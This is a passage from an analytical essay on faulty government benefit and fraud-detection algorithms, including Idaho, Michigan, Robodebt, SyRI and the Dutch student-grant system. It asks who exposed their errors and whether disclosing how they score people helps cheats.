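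Individual challenges had not exposed the pattern, although roughly 1,600 of them succeeded. DUO accused almost 10,000 students in about ten years. More than 6,000 appealed to the agency, and about one in five succeeded. Students also won about a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. After the journalists published their findings, the minister stopped the system in June 2023, and in November 2024 promised to reverse every decision based on it and compensate the students. The government reversed the decisions because of how DUO had selected people, so some of the students may really have broken the rules.

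### What the finders had to understand

| System | Main kind of error | Who exposed it | What they had to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Logic | Claimants' lawyers | How the software treated some conditions; how a state must adopt a rule |
| Idaho home care | Logic, from bad data | Claimants' lawyers and an expert | Which records the state had used to build the tool |
| Michigan unemployment benefit | Logic and data | A law professor, journalists and state reviewers | That fraud findings had surged; how the agency compared and averaged wages |
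| Robodebt | Logic and policy | Recipients, a tribunal member and lawyers | How averaging worked and what the law required |
| SyRI | Policy | Campaign groups and a court | That outsiders couldn't check the system |
| Rotterdam | Logic and policy | The city, then journalists | How scores changed when one fact changed |
| Student grants | Policy | Journalists, with help from lawyers | Which students DUO had accused |

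Only finding the Arkansas coding error and carrying out the Rotterdam reconstruction required examining how software turned facts about people into a result. Idaho's problem was visible in the records. In Michigan and at DUO, the first sign of trouble came from counting people, and a better explanation of each score wouldn't have supplied those counts.

The people affected still helped reveal errors. In Idaho, lawyers began investigating because so many people phoned to say their budgets had fallen for no reason they could see. Most of these people couldn't identify the error, but they could report that something had gone wrong to lawyers who were hearing from many others.

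### Whether explanations help people cheat

One reasonable argument for informing only operators is that cheats could learn to evade a fraud model. A student who knew that DUO looked for people living near their parents could register at a friend's address in another city. Missing fraud is also expensive. An audit found that Michigan had overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

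There is also evidence that people exploit a formula when they know it. Colombia used a points formula to decide which households were poor enough for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many households scored just inside the limit. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This suggests that much of the cheating came from officials who wanted votes, so giving the details only to operators would not fully prevent it.

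The Dutch state used the same argument to defend SyRI's secrecy. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law had too few safeguards to make up for the secrecy. The law didn't require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, or require an independent reviewer to check each project beforehand. The judgment therefore leaves room for an agency to keep some indicators from the public if it lets an independent reviewer examine them.

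In Idaho, the company that published the assessment booklet worried about "teaching to the test", meaning that people would learn which answers produced a bigger budget. The judge replied that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and that people couldn't prove a scoring mistake without seeing the booklet. He suggested showing them only the relevant pages, under a court order that protected the rest.

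The dispute resumed when Idaho chose a different assessment. This time the claimants asked to see the manual only after an assessment had led to a cut, when it was too late to change their answers. The publisher still refused. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho declined to let the state withhold the manual, because without it the assessment would remain a "black box". The judge suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help people instead.

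The risk of cheating also depends on which information is disclosed. People can't change their age to lower a Rotterdam risk score. Passing the Dutch language test would lower it, but the city wants people to do that anyway. A student can fake an address to change the recorded distance from their parents, so DUO would have had a better reason to keep that factor secret.

Once an agency accuses someone, it can usually explain the accusation without revealing how it selected that person. Martin needed to know that her weekly figures differed from her employer's, and telling her this would hardly have helped anyone cheat.

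### Errors that never became scandals

These cases don't show how often operators catch errors, because errors that staff fix quickly may never become public. Suppose 20 agencies install the same faulty system. Staff at 15 of them notice within a week and fix it, and journalists later expose four of the other five. Anyone who studied only those four would think that operators never catch errors, although staff at 15 of the 20 agencies did.

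This work is rarely visible to the public, but the Idaho lawsuit revealed some of it. The state used to let staff reconsider a budget after the tool had calculated it, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. People with the worst budgets were probably more likely to get a review, so the tool wasn't necessarily wrong 62% of the time, but the reviewers clearly did more than approve its results. Idaho then abolished these reviews.

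Before the damage spread, Arkansas, Michigan and Australia had also reduced what staff could do. Arkansas took away nurses' discretion over hours, Michigan let a computer make fraud findings, and Australia stopped routinely checking wages with employers. These scandals are therefore weak evidence against relying on operators who have time, information and authority, and better evidence that removing such operators is dangerous.

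The Michigan cases that involved staff and the DUO cases are stronger evidence against relying on operators, because people took part in those decisions and many errors or biased selections remained. But some DUO employees noticed possible discrimination and raised concerns, which the agency didn't investigate properly. Like Colleen Taylor in Australia, they recognised a problem but couldn't stop the system.

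An organisation can also stop a system before it does much harm. Amsterdam built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation and tried to remove its biases. When the city tested the model on real applications in 2023, the model still treated groups unequally and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. Rotterdam's tests came after four years of investigations, but before journalists had analysed its model.

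Successful appeals can be as hidden from the public as corrections by staff, as Carney's unpublished rulings were. Journalists, lawyers or courts are involved in nearly all public scandals because they make the errors public. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of errors that outsiders correct. To measure that share, agencies would have to count the errors that staff and claimants fix, including minor ones.

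This matters more as US states give AI more of the work of running benefits. Axios reported in June 2026 that states are using AI for some of the extra work created by stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, which will apply to Medicaid and food assistance from 2027. People can already lose benefits because they reported slightly different incomes on two applications. MiDAS treated such mismatches as fraud, but a caseworker could often resolve them with a phone call before payments stop.
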